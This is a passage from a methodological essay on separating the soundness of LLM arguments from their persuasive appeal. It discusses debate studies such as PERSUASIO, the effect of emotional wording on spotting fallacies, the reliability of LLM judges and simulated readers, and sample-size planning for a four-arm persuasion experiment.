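A truth advantage shows that people were more likely to accept true answers, but not that they had good reasons for doing so. In one conversation described by Jones and colleagues, a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to persuade a participant of the correct answer. This still counts as a success for the truth in the test's scoring.

Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. One human adviser claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity", and another said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. GPT-5's errors were mostly wrong details in otherwise correct arguments. In the billiard-ball puzzle, which compares the ball's smoothness with that of an Earth shrunk to the same size, it repeatedly gave Everest's height as about four times the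 correct value.

The human advisers therefore had a larger truth advantage than GPT-5 in that experiment (32 points versus 15), even though they made false statements in support of true answers about seven times as often. Ranking them for soundness by truth advantage would probably have put them in the wrong order.

A sound argument can also fail to persuade. The repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, because a third is 0.333… and three times that is both 0.999… and 1. Advisers found this true answer harder to defend than the false one, even though the argument for it is short. The truth advantage varied widely from puzzle to puzzle, so an evaluator could make it larger or smaller by choosing different questions.

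To measure what good reasoning adds, an evaluator could use only true answers and give some people a hint with no explanation, others a mistaken explanation, and others a valid explanation of the same length and tone. If these succeeded 25%, 60% and 65% of the time, adding even a mistaken explanation would raise the success rate by 35 percentage points, and making the reasoning valid would raise it by only 5 more.

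## Scoring soundness and appeal separately on the same debates

An evaluator can also separate soundness from appeal by collecting ordinary debates and scoring each one twice, once for how good the arguments are and once for how much they appeal to people. This doesn't require rewriting arguments or assigning anyone a side. If one model argues well and another merely sounds good, the two models should rank differently on the two scores.

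Scoring soundness and appeal separately works for any transcript, including debates about questions with no known answer. But because the evaluator doesn't vary anything, the comparison depends on how accurate the two scores are. If her soundness score partly measures appeal, the scores will agree too closely. If it is noisy or measures something else, they will disagree even when the sound arguments are also the appealing ones.

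### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of what makes an argument good and sorted them under three main qualities:

- An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. This is close to soundness, but the premises need only be rationally worthy of belief, not true.
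- Argumentation is effective if it persuades its target audience.
- Argumentation is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering the objections that someone could anticipate.

A careful comparison of twenty cities may be a cogent case for a congestion charge, but it may not be effective if it's in an appendix that nobody finishes reading. A case that ignores people who can't afford the charge isn't very reasonable, even if it's cogent and effective.

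Three experts scored 304 short texts from debate websites on these qualities and twelve others, from 1 to 3. Their scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. The experts estimated how effective the texts were, and nobody measured whether the texts persuaded anyone, so the correlation doesn't show that good arguments persuade people. Each expert also gave both scores to the same text, so an expert who liked a text may have marked it up on both. An evaluator who wants two separate scores should get them from different people.

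The experts often disagreed with each other too. The two who agreed most about cogency had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A majority of the experts gave the top score for answering likely objections to only one of the 304 texts, so this part of reasonableness would hardly distinguish one ordinary debate post from another.

### A debate with formal rules

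In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had members of the public judge how persuasive the debaters were, and used a set of formal rules to determine who had won. They built a debating platform called PERSUASIO around a system that Henry Prakken published in 2006.

Prakken's system sorts everything a debater says into six kinds of move. It also records each debater's commitments, the statements that he or she has publicly accepted. In a debate about the congestion charge, the moves might be:

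| Move | Example | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The charge will speed up the buses." | Adds the claim |
| Why | "Why would it do that?" | None |
| Since | "Since there will be fewer cars in the way." | Adds the reason |
| Question | "What do you think of parking fees?" | None |
| Concede | "I accept that there will be fewer cars." | Adds the opponent's statement |
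| Retract | "I no longer think the buses will be faster." | Removes the statement |

The rules limit how a debater can respond to each move. A debater who is asked "why" can give a reason, make another claim or retract. Debaters can concede minor points without penalty, but they lose if they concede the opponent's opening claim or retract their own.

All the debates were about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine configurations of large language models, each arguing from the left or the right. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each debated in a plain version, a multi-agent version and a multi-agent version that could also look up examples in a database of political arguments. In the multi-agent versions, some components drafted sentences for each permitted move and another chose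 the most persuasive ones.

There were 192 debates: 144 between two models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between two students. Students didn't know whether their opponent was human. If nobody had lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes in debates with a student, the platform recorded a draw.

For the other score, the researchers showed people pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and asked which Speaker A "presented the more persuasive arguments". They used six pairs of excerpts for each of the 231 possible pairings of the 22 debaters, and seven people judged each pair of excerpts, giving 9,702 judgements in total.

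### From wins to rankings

Counting wins would be unfair to debaters who happened to meet strong opponents. Robinson and colleagues instead used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The program finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins, then ranks the debaters by strength. A draw counts as half a win for each side.

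The model can compare debaters who never met. Suppose Ann beats Bob 70% of the time, so her odds are 7 to 3, and Bob beats Carol with the same odds. The odds multiply, so Ann should beat Carol with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. This assumes that one number describes each debater, so the prediction will be wrong if Carol is unusually good at answering Ann's favourite argument.

The researchers fitted the model once to the debate results and once to the public's judgements. All nine model configurations took the top nine places in the crowd ranking, but they did less well in the formal one:

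| Configuration | Crowd rank | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent with database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, multi-agent | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent with database | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, plain | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, plain | 9 | 12 |

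A student came first in the formal ranking, and students took five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its table lists five). Robinson and colleagues conclude that there is a systematic gap between the models' rhetorical fluency and the strength of their arguments.

That is a stronger conclusion than the table supports. Six configurations fell and three rose, and the two that fell furthest account for most of the places lost. The models' average rank went from 5 to 8, while the students' went from 16 to about 14, so the models still did better on average. Because the models filled the top nine places in the first ranking, their average couldn't improve, and any different second ranking would probably have worsened it.

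The researchers report three measures of how far apart the two rankings are. Kendall's distance, the share of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders, was 0.381 (88 of 231 pairs). Two random rankings would average 0.5. Spearman's footrule, the total number of places debaters moved divided by the maximum possible, was 0.504. Debaters moved 5.5 places on average, compared with about 7.3 for random rankings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.410.

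So the rankings agreed somewhat more than random ones usually would. Robinson and colleagues didn't test whether the agreement could be due to chance, but a standard approximation suggests that random rankings would agree at least this well on Kendall's measure about 6% of the time.

### Soundness or readiness to concede?

The formal score would measure soundness if debaters gave up exactly when they had run out of good reasons. Prakken's rules put some pressure on them to do so, since a debater has to answer challenges and can't quietly drop a commitment. But the rules don't require the reasons to be good, so "Since Tuesdays are lucky" is a permitted answer to "Why will the charge speed up the buses?" A debater who keeps inventing reasons like this and never concedes will get at least a draw.

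A debater loses if she changes her mind after hearing a better argument, even though many people would call changing it reasonable. Her opponent wins whether his argument was sound or just impressed her. The formal score is therefore closer to measuring how well debaters persuade their opponents, and how stubborn they are, than how well they reason.

The appendix shows that each LLM also judged whether it had lost. After a concession, the platform asked the model whether it had conceded its opponent's opening claim, and after a retraction, whether it had withdrawn its own. GPT-4o made these judgments for the students. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may concede defeat more readily than others, and suggest comparing the models' own verdicts with those of a neutral judge.

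The multi-agent versions also had more opportunities to concede. Whenever the rules allowed a concession, one component drafted three, with phrases such as "I accept" or "I admit". The component that chose the final sentences had instructions to treat concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves, but it could still choose them. Concessions could explain why two of these versions fell 12 places without reasoning any worse than the plain versions. They don't explain everything, because the multi-agent version of Grok 3 came third. Counting how often each version conceded, and reading which points it conceded, would test this explanation better than the ranking does.

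The LLMs also had trouble recognising the moves. When the researchers tested three of them on 60 sentences, their F1 scores were only about 0.60 to 0.62. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing a category and applying it wrongly. The models mostly confused "why" with "question", a mistake that can't directly end a debate. But when the researchers removed both categories, GPT-4o still scored only about 0.75, so it also misclassified moves that could matter more.

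### How much of the gap is noise?

Members of the public often disagreed about which speaker was more persuasive (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.188). Low agreement is normal for such questions. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) cites a similar task in which agreement was 0.12 on a related scale.

Low agreement matters less here than it would if the ranking depended on a few people's opinions, because each debater's crowd rank comes from 882 judgements and individual tastes largely cancel out in a sample that large. The rankings from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning people all closely matched the overall ranking, partly because it includes their judgements.

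The formal ranking is much less certain. The 13 students filled 60 places in the debates, so each debated fewer than five times on average. The comparison between humans and LLMs depends on only 36 debates between a student and a model. Plain Mistral Medium, which came second, never debated a student. The Bradley-Terry model placed it above most of the students because it did well against other LLMs.

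Noise like this makes two scores look more different than they are. If reliability is the correlation we would expect between a score and a repeat of the same measurement, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Suppose the crowd ranking has a reliability of 0.95 and the formal ranking 0.4, though both figures are guesses. Even if soundness and appeal were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only √(0.95 × 0.4), or about 0.62. The correlation between the published rankings is about 0.40, so noise could account for much of the gap between that and a perfect correlation. Running the debates again and comparing the new formal ranking with the original would show how much.

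Robinson and colleagues also found that right-leaning people's judgements were closer to the formal ranking, and they cautiously suggest that this group may give more weight to logic. But if the formal ranking mostly reflects who conceded, agreeing with it isn't evidence of giving more weight to logic.

The results may not apply to other subjects or newer models. Questions about immigration and welfare depend heavily on values, and some students said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may concede more or less often.

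The study gives good evidence that people reading short excerpts found these models more persuasive than these students. It also suggests that impressing an onlooker and getting an opponent to give up are different skills. But it is weak evidence that the models' arguments were unsound, because nobody checked whether their premises were true or supported their conclusions.

### Emotional wording and fallacies

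Separate scores for soundness and appeal are more informative when the experimenter also alters the arguments and sees which score changes. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) did this with emotional wording in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*. They took 200 short arguments that each contained one of five fallacies, such as attacking a person instead of a claim. Four LLMs then made the arguments more emotional, producing 800 new versions.

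One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people are keeping them. An LLM added a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room. The new sentence doesn't make the inference any better, so ideally readers would find the fallacy just as often in both versions.

Three people read each argument, chose which of the five fallacies it contained, if any, and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5. Fallacy detection is an F1 score in this table, and convincingness is in standard deviations from each reader's average:

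| Version | Fallacy detection | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| With a mental picture added | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| With emotionally loaded words | 0.473 | −0.07 |
| With a personal story added | 0.468 | 0.10 |

On average, emotional wording reduced fallacy detection by about 14.5% but increased convincingness by 0.04 standard deviations. Loaded words made fallacies harder to identify and the arguments slightly less convincing. An evaluator who measured only convincingness would have concluded that emotional wording had almost no effect.

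The fall in detection is less alarming than it sounds because readers had to name the right fallacy to score a point. A reader who saw that an argument was bad but chose the wrong label counted as having failed. The share of arguments that readers called fallacious at all fell only from about 91% to 86%.

Rewriting may also have changed some of the fallacies. In an earlier check of eight LLMs, 89% of the rewrites kept the original reasoning. Chen and colleagues then chose the models and techniques that preserved the reasoning best, so the final figure was probably higher. But if an LLM turned one fallacy into another, a reader who correctly identified the new one would have been marked wrong.

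Every argument in the study was fallacious, so we don't know how often readers would have found fallacies in good arguments. A reader who called every argument fallacious would have appeared to be perfect at detecting fallacies. The arguments also came from educational websites and were mostly weak, with 59% of ratings at the lowest possible score. Emotional wording might add more to a stronger argument.

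Readers rated arguments in which they found no fallacy about 0.9 standard deviations more convincing than average. They may find an argument more convincing when they miss a fallacy in it, but they may also look less hard for faults in an argument that already convinces them.

### Can a language model judge soundness?

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so an LLM could give the soundness score instead. Recent evidence on how well this works is mixed, and much of it comes from law, where experts judge arguments professionally.

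*AppellateGen* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between an LLM's scores for logical reasoning and those of legal experts on 50 cases. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), the LLM judges were consistent, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.16 to 0.33. Human scores in that study clustered near the top of the scale, which makes high correlations harder to get. Still, a judge can be consistent without measuring the right thing, for example by always giving longer arguments higher marks.

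Appeal can also affect an LLM's verdict on soundness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), LLMs took a Polish legal qualifying exam. The examiners said the best models wrote judgments that could look professional to a non-expert but failed as legal work. Another LLM's marks differed substantially from the examiners' own. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes earlier findings that LLM judges often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. A judge told to ignore style may therefore still be influenced by it.

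By contrast, *BriefMe* (2025) reports that an LLM's scores for legal arguments earned higher ratings than human assessors' scores. The LLM also wrote a justification for each score. If the raters read these justifications, they may have been responding to how well the LLM explained its scores rather than how accurate the scores were.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether LLM judges respond to things that should be irrelevant. They asked LLMs to decide between opposing arguments in 15 court cases on which the original judges had disagreed. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% of trials for the most consistent LLM judges and 58% for the least consistent, which is about the rate expected from random choice.

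The study also lacked a firm human standard to compare these judges with. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, when they would have agreed on about 90 by guessing. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the LLM judges did. But the LLM judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate did.

LLM judges can also be persuaded by bad arguments, and will then give them high soundness scores. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions they had already answered correctly, giving them up to three fallacious arguments for a wrong answer to each. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 kept its correct answer 48% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 did so 90% of the time. Both models are old. The arguments could also include invented facts, so some of the failures may have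 come from accepting false premises rather than missing fallacies.

An evaluator should therefore test an LLM judge before relying on it. She can show it every pair of arguments in both orders and discard it if its verdicts often change with the order. She can also give it pairs of arguments that differ only in a planted flaw. If it doesn't score the flawed versions lower, she has little reason to trust its soundness scores for real debates, even if its verdicts are consistent.

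### Finding a text persuasive and being persuaded

The appeal score can go wrong too. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have used "persuasion" for several different outcomes, including which of two arguments people call more convincing, whether people say they changed their minds, and how their attitudes differ before and after reading.

PERSUASIO's crowd ranking is based on people's answers about which speaker had the more persuasive arguments. The researchers didn't ask what people thought about immigration or welfare before and after reading. A resident who opposes a congestion charge could sincerely say that its supporter argued more persuasively and still oppose it as much as before. She might also be guessing what would persuade other people, and could guess wrong.

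*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. Each test paired a successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion. When five LLMs scored each reply's persuasiveness without seeing the original post, the successful reply got the higher score only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

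The LLMs in that test had no information about the person whose reaction they were predicting. The same reply might persuade one person and annoy another, and the unsuccessful replies were on similar subjects, so even a perfect judge of general persuasiveness would have made many mistakes. The result shows that an LLM's persuasiveness score is a very poor substitute for asking the person who read the argument. Human raters may do better, but an evaluator would have to check that.

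An evaluator could measure belief change directly by giving each participant one excerpt and asking for their opinion before and after reading it. This takes more people than comparing excerpts side by side. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two debaters requires about 392 readers for each, or about 8,600 for all 22 debaters in PERSUASIO. The crowd ranking in PERSUASIO needed 3,234. Comparing only two models would take fewer than 800.

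## A worked evaluation of two models

Suppose a company has two models, A and B, and wants to know which one argues better. The models and their scores are imaginary, but the sample sizes come from standard formulas.

### Influence or help with reasoning?

The company should decide what it wants to find out before it chooses a score, because the model with more influence over people may be worse at helping them reason.

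If the company is worried about influence, it should use the total persuasion effect. If a chatbot persuades someone to make a bad investment, they lose the same money whether it used evidence, flattery or their hope of retiring early. Jones and colleagues point out that an unreliable model's advice can do harm only to the extent that people accept it. Outcomes also matter in some laws. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

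But the total effect also rises when a model gets better at persuading people of nonsense. To find out whether a model helps people reason, the company needs to know how much the model's persuasiveness depends on good reasons. Sensitivity to soundness measures this as the persuasion effect of good support minus that of flawed support.

Sensitivity matters most when people can't check the advice afterwards. In the puzzle experiments, people learned to distrust a consistently wrong adviser only if someone told them the right answers, and Jones and colleagues warn that in many domains nobody will tell them. For example, a woman who changes jobs on a chatbot's advice will never find out what would have happened if she had stayed, so her main protection is that a bad argument should persuade her less than a good one.

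### Four arms

The evaluator randomly divides people into groups, called arms, and gives each arm a different text. Everyone then answers the same question on a scale from 0 to 100: "How likely is it that a congestion charge would make the city's buses a quarter faster?" The scores show how many points higher each average was than the average of people who read no message about the charge:

| Arm | What people read | Model A | Model B |
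|---|---|---|---|
| No message | A text about something else | 0 | 0 |
| Claim only | The charge will make the buses a quarter faster, so you'll get home sooner | 6 | 2 |
| Flawed support | The same, plus figures from a city that also bought faster buses that year | 8 | 3 |
| Good support | The same, plus figures from a city that only repainted its bus stops that year | 9 | 7 |

Subtracting each score from the one below it gives:

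| What was added | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the promised consequence | 6 | 2 |
| Some support, even though it was flawed | 2 | 1 |
| Good support instead of flawed support | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

A persuades people more, but only 1 of its 9 points depends on the support being good, compared with 4 of B's 7. If these differences are real, A is the bigger worry for a company concerned about influence, and B is the better choice for one that wants an adviser.

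The claim-only arm serves the same purpose as the bare hints in the puzzle experiments. It shows that A gains 6 points with no evidence, compared with 8 points with flawed support. Without this arm, the evaluator would see only the 8-point gain and might conclude that readers had accepted bad evidence.

Dropping the no-message arm and using the claim as the baseline would be a mistake. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) has a control condition in which people read a single sentence, such as "The penny should stay in circulation." That is reasonable for measuring what an argument adds to a claim. But here it would give A a score of 3 and B a score of 5, so the company would wrongly conclude that B was the more influential model.

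### Writing the texts

Both models should work from the same dossier of checked evidence. Otherwise, one might do better because it found a better study, even if it argued no better.

Each model writes its own claim-only and good-support texts. Human editors, who don't know which model wrote which text, then produce the flawed versions by planting one flaw in each, following the rules for matched pairs. Editors do this because having the models do it, though easier, would test how good they are at writing bad arguments. A model might also refuse, or make the flaw impossible to miss.

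The editors should introduce each kind of flaw equally often for both models. They should also make a harmless change of the same size to each good version, so that clumsy editing doesn't reveal which version is flawed. The claim-only text will be shorter, but they can lengthen it with neutral details, such as the hours when the charge applies.

If the models could choose what to argue for, one might score well by picking popular conclusions. The evaluator should therefore draw the conclusions at random and give both models the same ones. For the congestion charge, the possible conclusions might be "the buses will become faster" and "small shops will lose trade". Both need real evidence behind them, because a model could make a false claim look well supported only by inventing evidence.

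Researchers have other ways of assigning sides. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue for a proposition if the person's agreement was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. This leaves people plenty of room to move toward GPT-5's side. However, people who give an extreme answer often give a less extreme one when asked again. Without a control group to measure that drift, it looks like persuasion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave half their participants a negated version of each statement, which keeps a general tendency to agree from looking like support for one side.

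Before the main experiment, the texts should go through the same checks as any matched pair. Judges should rate the evidence, and a separate group of readers should rate the promised benefit and how easy each text is to follow. Fact-checkers should also confirm the claims in the good version.

Judges may need help to ignore style. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) describes work by Wu and Aji in which both human and LLM raters preferred polished answers with factual errors to correct answers that were shorter or less grammatical. To address this, Wu and Aji had raters score accuracy and fluency separately, much like scoring debates once for soundness and once for appeal.

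### When the subtraction misleads

If a planted flaw makes B's text harder to read, part of B's 4-point sensitivity comes from fluency. If the awkward wording alone lowers the flawed version's score by 2 points, B's real sensitivity is only 2 points, but the subtraction couldn't show this. The readers' fluency ratings would show the problem but not how many points it accounted for, so it's better to fix the text than to adjust the score.

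The effects of the promise and the evidence may not be additive either. Suppose only a tenth of readers are open to changing their minds, and each moves 90 points once convinced. Then no message can score more than 9. If A's promise of getting home sooner convinces two thirds of these readers, it scores 6, and even perfect evidence can add only 3 more. The same evidence might have scored 9 without the promise. A's 1 point therefore measures how much good support adds to A's particular promise, not how much that support could achieve alone.

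Large changes in a few people are plausible. When Moore and colleagues asked people to report their belief after every message, 44 of the 84 people whose answers they grouped hardly moved, while the other 40 moved by about 44 points on average. An evaluator should therefore look at the distribution of changes as well as the average.

To find out whether the evidence persuades less when it accompanies the promise, she could add arms in which the same evidence supports a dull consequence. But testing for an interaction, where one effect depends on another, takes many more people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) planned for 450 people in each of four groups, which gave it a 90% chance of detecting an interaction of a third of a standard deviation, the size it expected. That is about 8 points if the standard deviation is 25. To detect an interaction of 2 points, our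 evaluator would need about 4,900 people in each of the four arms.

Flawed support can also make a message less persuasive than the bare claim, as some of the weak exam arguments may have done. If A's scores had been 0, 6, 4 and 9, its sensitivity would have been 5 points, but 2 of those points would have come from the flawed version scoring below the bare claim.

Finally, a small gap may be due to the evidence rather than the readers. Suppose the judges estimate how far each text should move a reader who starts at 50. They think B used the dossier well, so its good version should move her to 75 and its flawed version to 55. A left out the best figures, so its good version should move her only to 60, and its flawed version to 55. The difference in evidence therefore justified a gap of 20 points for B and 5 for A. The actual gaps were 4 points and 1 point, a fifth of the justified gap in each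 case. Readers were equally responsive to both models' evidence, but A gave them less to respond to. The company would still have reason to prefer B, but it should ask A's developers to improve how A selects evidence, rather than worry that A's style had stopped people from thinking.

### How many people?

In the earlier sample-size formula for 80% power, n = 15.7 / d², d is the difference to detect, expressed as a number of standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 25 points, each arm needs about 9,800 / δ² people, where δ is the same difference in points.

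A pre-test can reduce this number considerably. Much of the spread in people's answers exists before they read anything, because some start at 20 and others at 80. If the evaluator asks the question beforehand and adjusts for the answers, she can multiply n by 1 − ρ², according to *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, a guide for medical trials. Here ρ is the correlation between people's answers before and after. With a correlation of 0.8, she needs only 36% as many people:

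| Comparison | Difference | No pre-test | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's good and flawed support | 1 | 9,800 | 3,530 | 5,400 |
| B's good and flawed support | 4 | 613 | 220 | 340 |
| A's and B's total effects | 2 | 2,450 | 880 | 1,350 |
| A's and B's sensitivity | 3 | 2,180 | 785 | 1,200 |

Measuring the 3-point difference in the last row takes more people than you might expect because that row compares two differences, and the four averages behind them all contain error.

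Suppose the evaluator plans for B's 4-point gap and recruits 613 people per arm without a pre-test. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity will be about 1.2 to 6.8 for B and −1.8 to 3.8 for A. The experiment hasn't shown that the models differ in their sensitivity to soundness, even though only B's interval excludes zero, because the difference between them is 3 points with an interval of −1.0 to 7.0.

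The two models can share a no-message arm, which makes seven arms altogether. With a pre-test correlation of 0.8, about 6,200 people would be enough to compare both the total effects and the sensitivities. Reliably detecting A's 1-point gap would take nearly 25,000 people.

Many persuasion studies are much smaller because they look for bigger effects. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, planned for about 70 people per group. With groups that size, our evaluator could reliably detect a difference of about 12 points between two arms, or 7 with a good pre-test. *Successive Training Stages* calculated that it needed 731 people in five groups, but only to test whether the groups differed at all. A would easily pass such a test because 9 is far above 0, and the evaluator would have learned nothing about its sensitivity.

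A correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) assumed that people's first answers would explain 45% of the variation in their later ones, which means a correlation of about 0.67. With 220 people per arm, that correlation would reduce our evaluator's chance of detecting B's 4-point gap from 80% to about 62%. She should estimate the correlation in a pilot.

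*Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* (Clifton, Birks and Clifton, 2018) shows that the required sample also depends on whether researchers analyse final scores, changes in score, or final scores adjusted for the starting score. Subtracting each person's first answer from their second multiplies n by 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8 that is 0.4, nearly as good as adjusting, but at 0.3 it is 1.4, so she would need a larger sample than with no pre-test.

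Asking people for their opinion first may change how they respond to the message, but *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reports six studies in which doing so introduced little or no bias. In the published version, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) recommend such designs "whenever possible". However, all six studies used convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers, who may not respond as other people do, as *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes. A longer survey can also lose participants, according to *balancing precision and retention in experimental design*. If participants drop out at random, a pre-test that correlates at 0.8 with the post-test would still be worthwhile after losing half of them, but at a correlation of 0.3, losing one in ten would cancel the benefit.

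Giving each participant several topics, as with the matched pairs, also reduces the number of participants needed. Liu and colleagues simulated their quiz 1,000 times using data from a 35-person pilot and found it efficient to give each participant ten questions instead of five.

The evaluator also has to decide what difference would be too small to matter. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) chose 0.15 standard deviations because that meant a 25% reduction in the model's persuasiveness, and says it has no scientific justification for the number. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, but setting it beforehand stops the evaluator from picking one that suits her results.

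To show that a model is *insensitive* to soundness, she needs to define a range of negligible sensitivity, because a non-significant gap isn't enough. Suppose she chooses −2 to 2 points. If the true sensitivity is zero, she needs about 2,680 people per arm, or 960 with a good pre-test, for an 80% chance of showing that it lies within that range. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* preregistered limits of this kind.

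### Simulated readers

Recruiting 6,200 people is expensive, so the company may want to use simulated readers, which are LLMs told to answer as particular people would. Roy used them to test nine models with 18 imaginary personas, which took 135,000 prompts per model. Using simulated readers also avoided exposing real people to propaganda about the war in Ukraine.

Roy's score measures how far a simulated reader's beliefs change. Before and after an argument, the reader answers five questions about the same statement, such as whether it is true and whether it is false. The program turns the probabilities that the LLM gives to each possible answer into five numbers between 0 and 1, then rescales them to add up to 1. If P is the list before the argument, Q is the list after it, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

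JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) over the five questions. The score is 0 if the two lists are the same and can't exceed about 0.69.

In Roy's example, a reader who starts out disbelieving a statement comes to believe it, going from (0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9). The first numbers in each list come from questions asking whether the statement is false. After rescaling, the divergence is about 0.17. A reader who went from belief to disbelief would get the same score.

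Ignoring the direction of belief change worked for Roy, who let the models argue for or against each statement and only wanted to know how much beliefs had moved. But it would not work in the four-arm design. If good support raised belief by 5 points and flawed support lowered it by 5, both might get the same score, and the model would seem insensitive to soundness. ConvinceMe, an older benchmark from Google, avoids this by making the score negative when belief falls.

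The rescaling can also hide persuasion. Suppose all five answers are coded so that a higher number means more belief, and a reader goes from 0.2 to 0.8 on every question. Both lists become 0.2 for every answer after rescaling, so the divergence is zero even though the reader has changed her mind. Because the divergence is never negative, random changes also look like persuasion. An evaluator should therefore give some simulated readers an irrelevant paragraph and score it the same way. A simpler solution is to ask readers to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after reading, then subtract the first rating from the second.

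None of this helps if the simulated readers don't respond as people do, which Roy didn't test. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary LLM readers are especially bad at the comparison our evaluator needs. They created a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true or false. The LLM readers moved 8 to 10 points further on a 100-point scale for the naive persuader than for GPT-5's arguments. One reader's belief went from 3 to 92 after the repetition but didn't change after GPT-5's arguments. Readers like these would give both of our models a very high claim-only score.

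Moore and colleagues also built a simulated reader that keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them according to explicit rules. The naive persuader changed this reader's beliefs less than GPT-5 did. Among six persuaders, the naive one came first or second with the ordinary LLM readers and last with the rule-based reader, so a ranking of models can depend on which simulated reader is used. The rule-based reader seems more sensible, but there is little evidence that it resembles people. Its advantage in predicting real people's answers was tiny, and the comparison with the naive persuader included no human readers. The hint experiment showed that real people do sometimes accept a bare claim.

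Pohl and colleagues made a more direct comparison by simulating each of 391 people individually. When the models were given a person's starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant bias in predicting that person's later opinion. Without it, all six failed, even though they were given the person's age, personality and other details. The simulated people also changed their opinions more often than the real people did, but by less.

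An average without significant bias can still be too inaccurate. Claude Opus 4.6's predictions differed from people's answers by an average of 0.058 steps on a five-point scale, or about 1.5 points out of 100, which is more than A's entire sensitivity. The error would cancel out if it were the same for good and flawed support, but there is little reason to expect that, because the models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing.

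Using several LLMs doesn't solve the problem. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether eight LLMs could tell if replies on Change My View had changed the original poster's mind. The LLMs were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed with each other much more than with the people, so a panel of them could be unanimous and wrong. People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that introduced new content, while the LLMs were more likely to pick replies that stayed close to the original post. An LLM reader in our evaluation could therefore undervalue the new evidence that separates a good argument from a bare claim.

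Simulated readers also tend to show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of LLMs with 156 published experiments. The LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in people. If A's real sensitivity is close to zero, simulated readers could easily make it look substantial.

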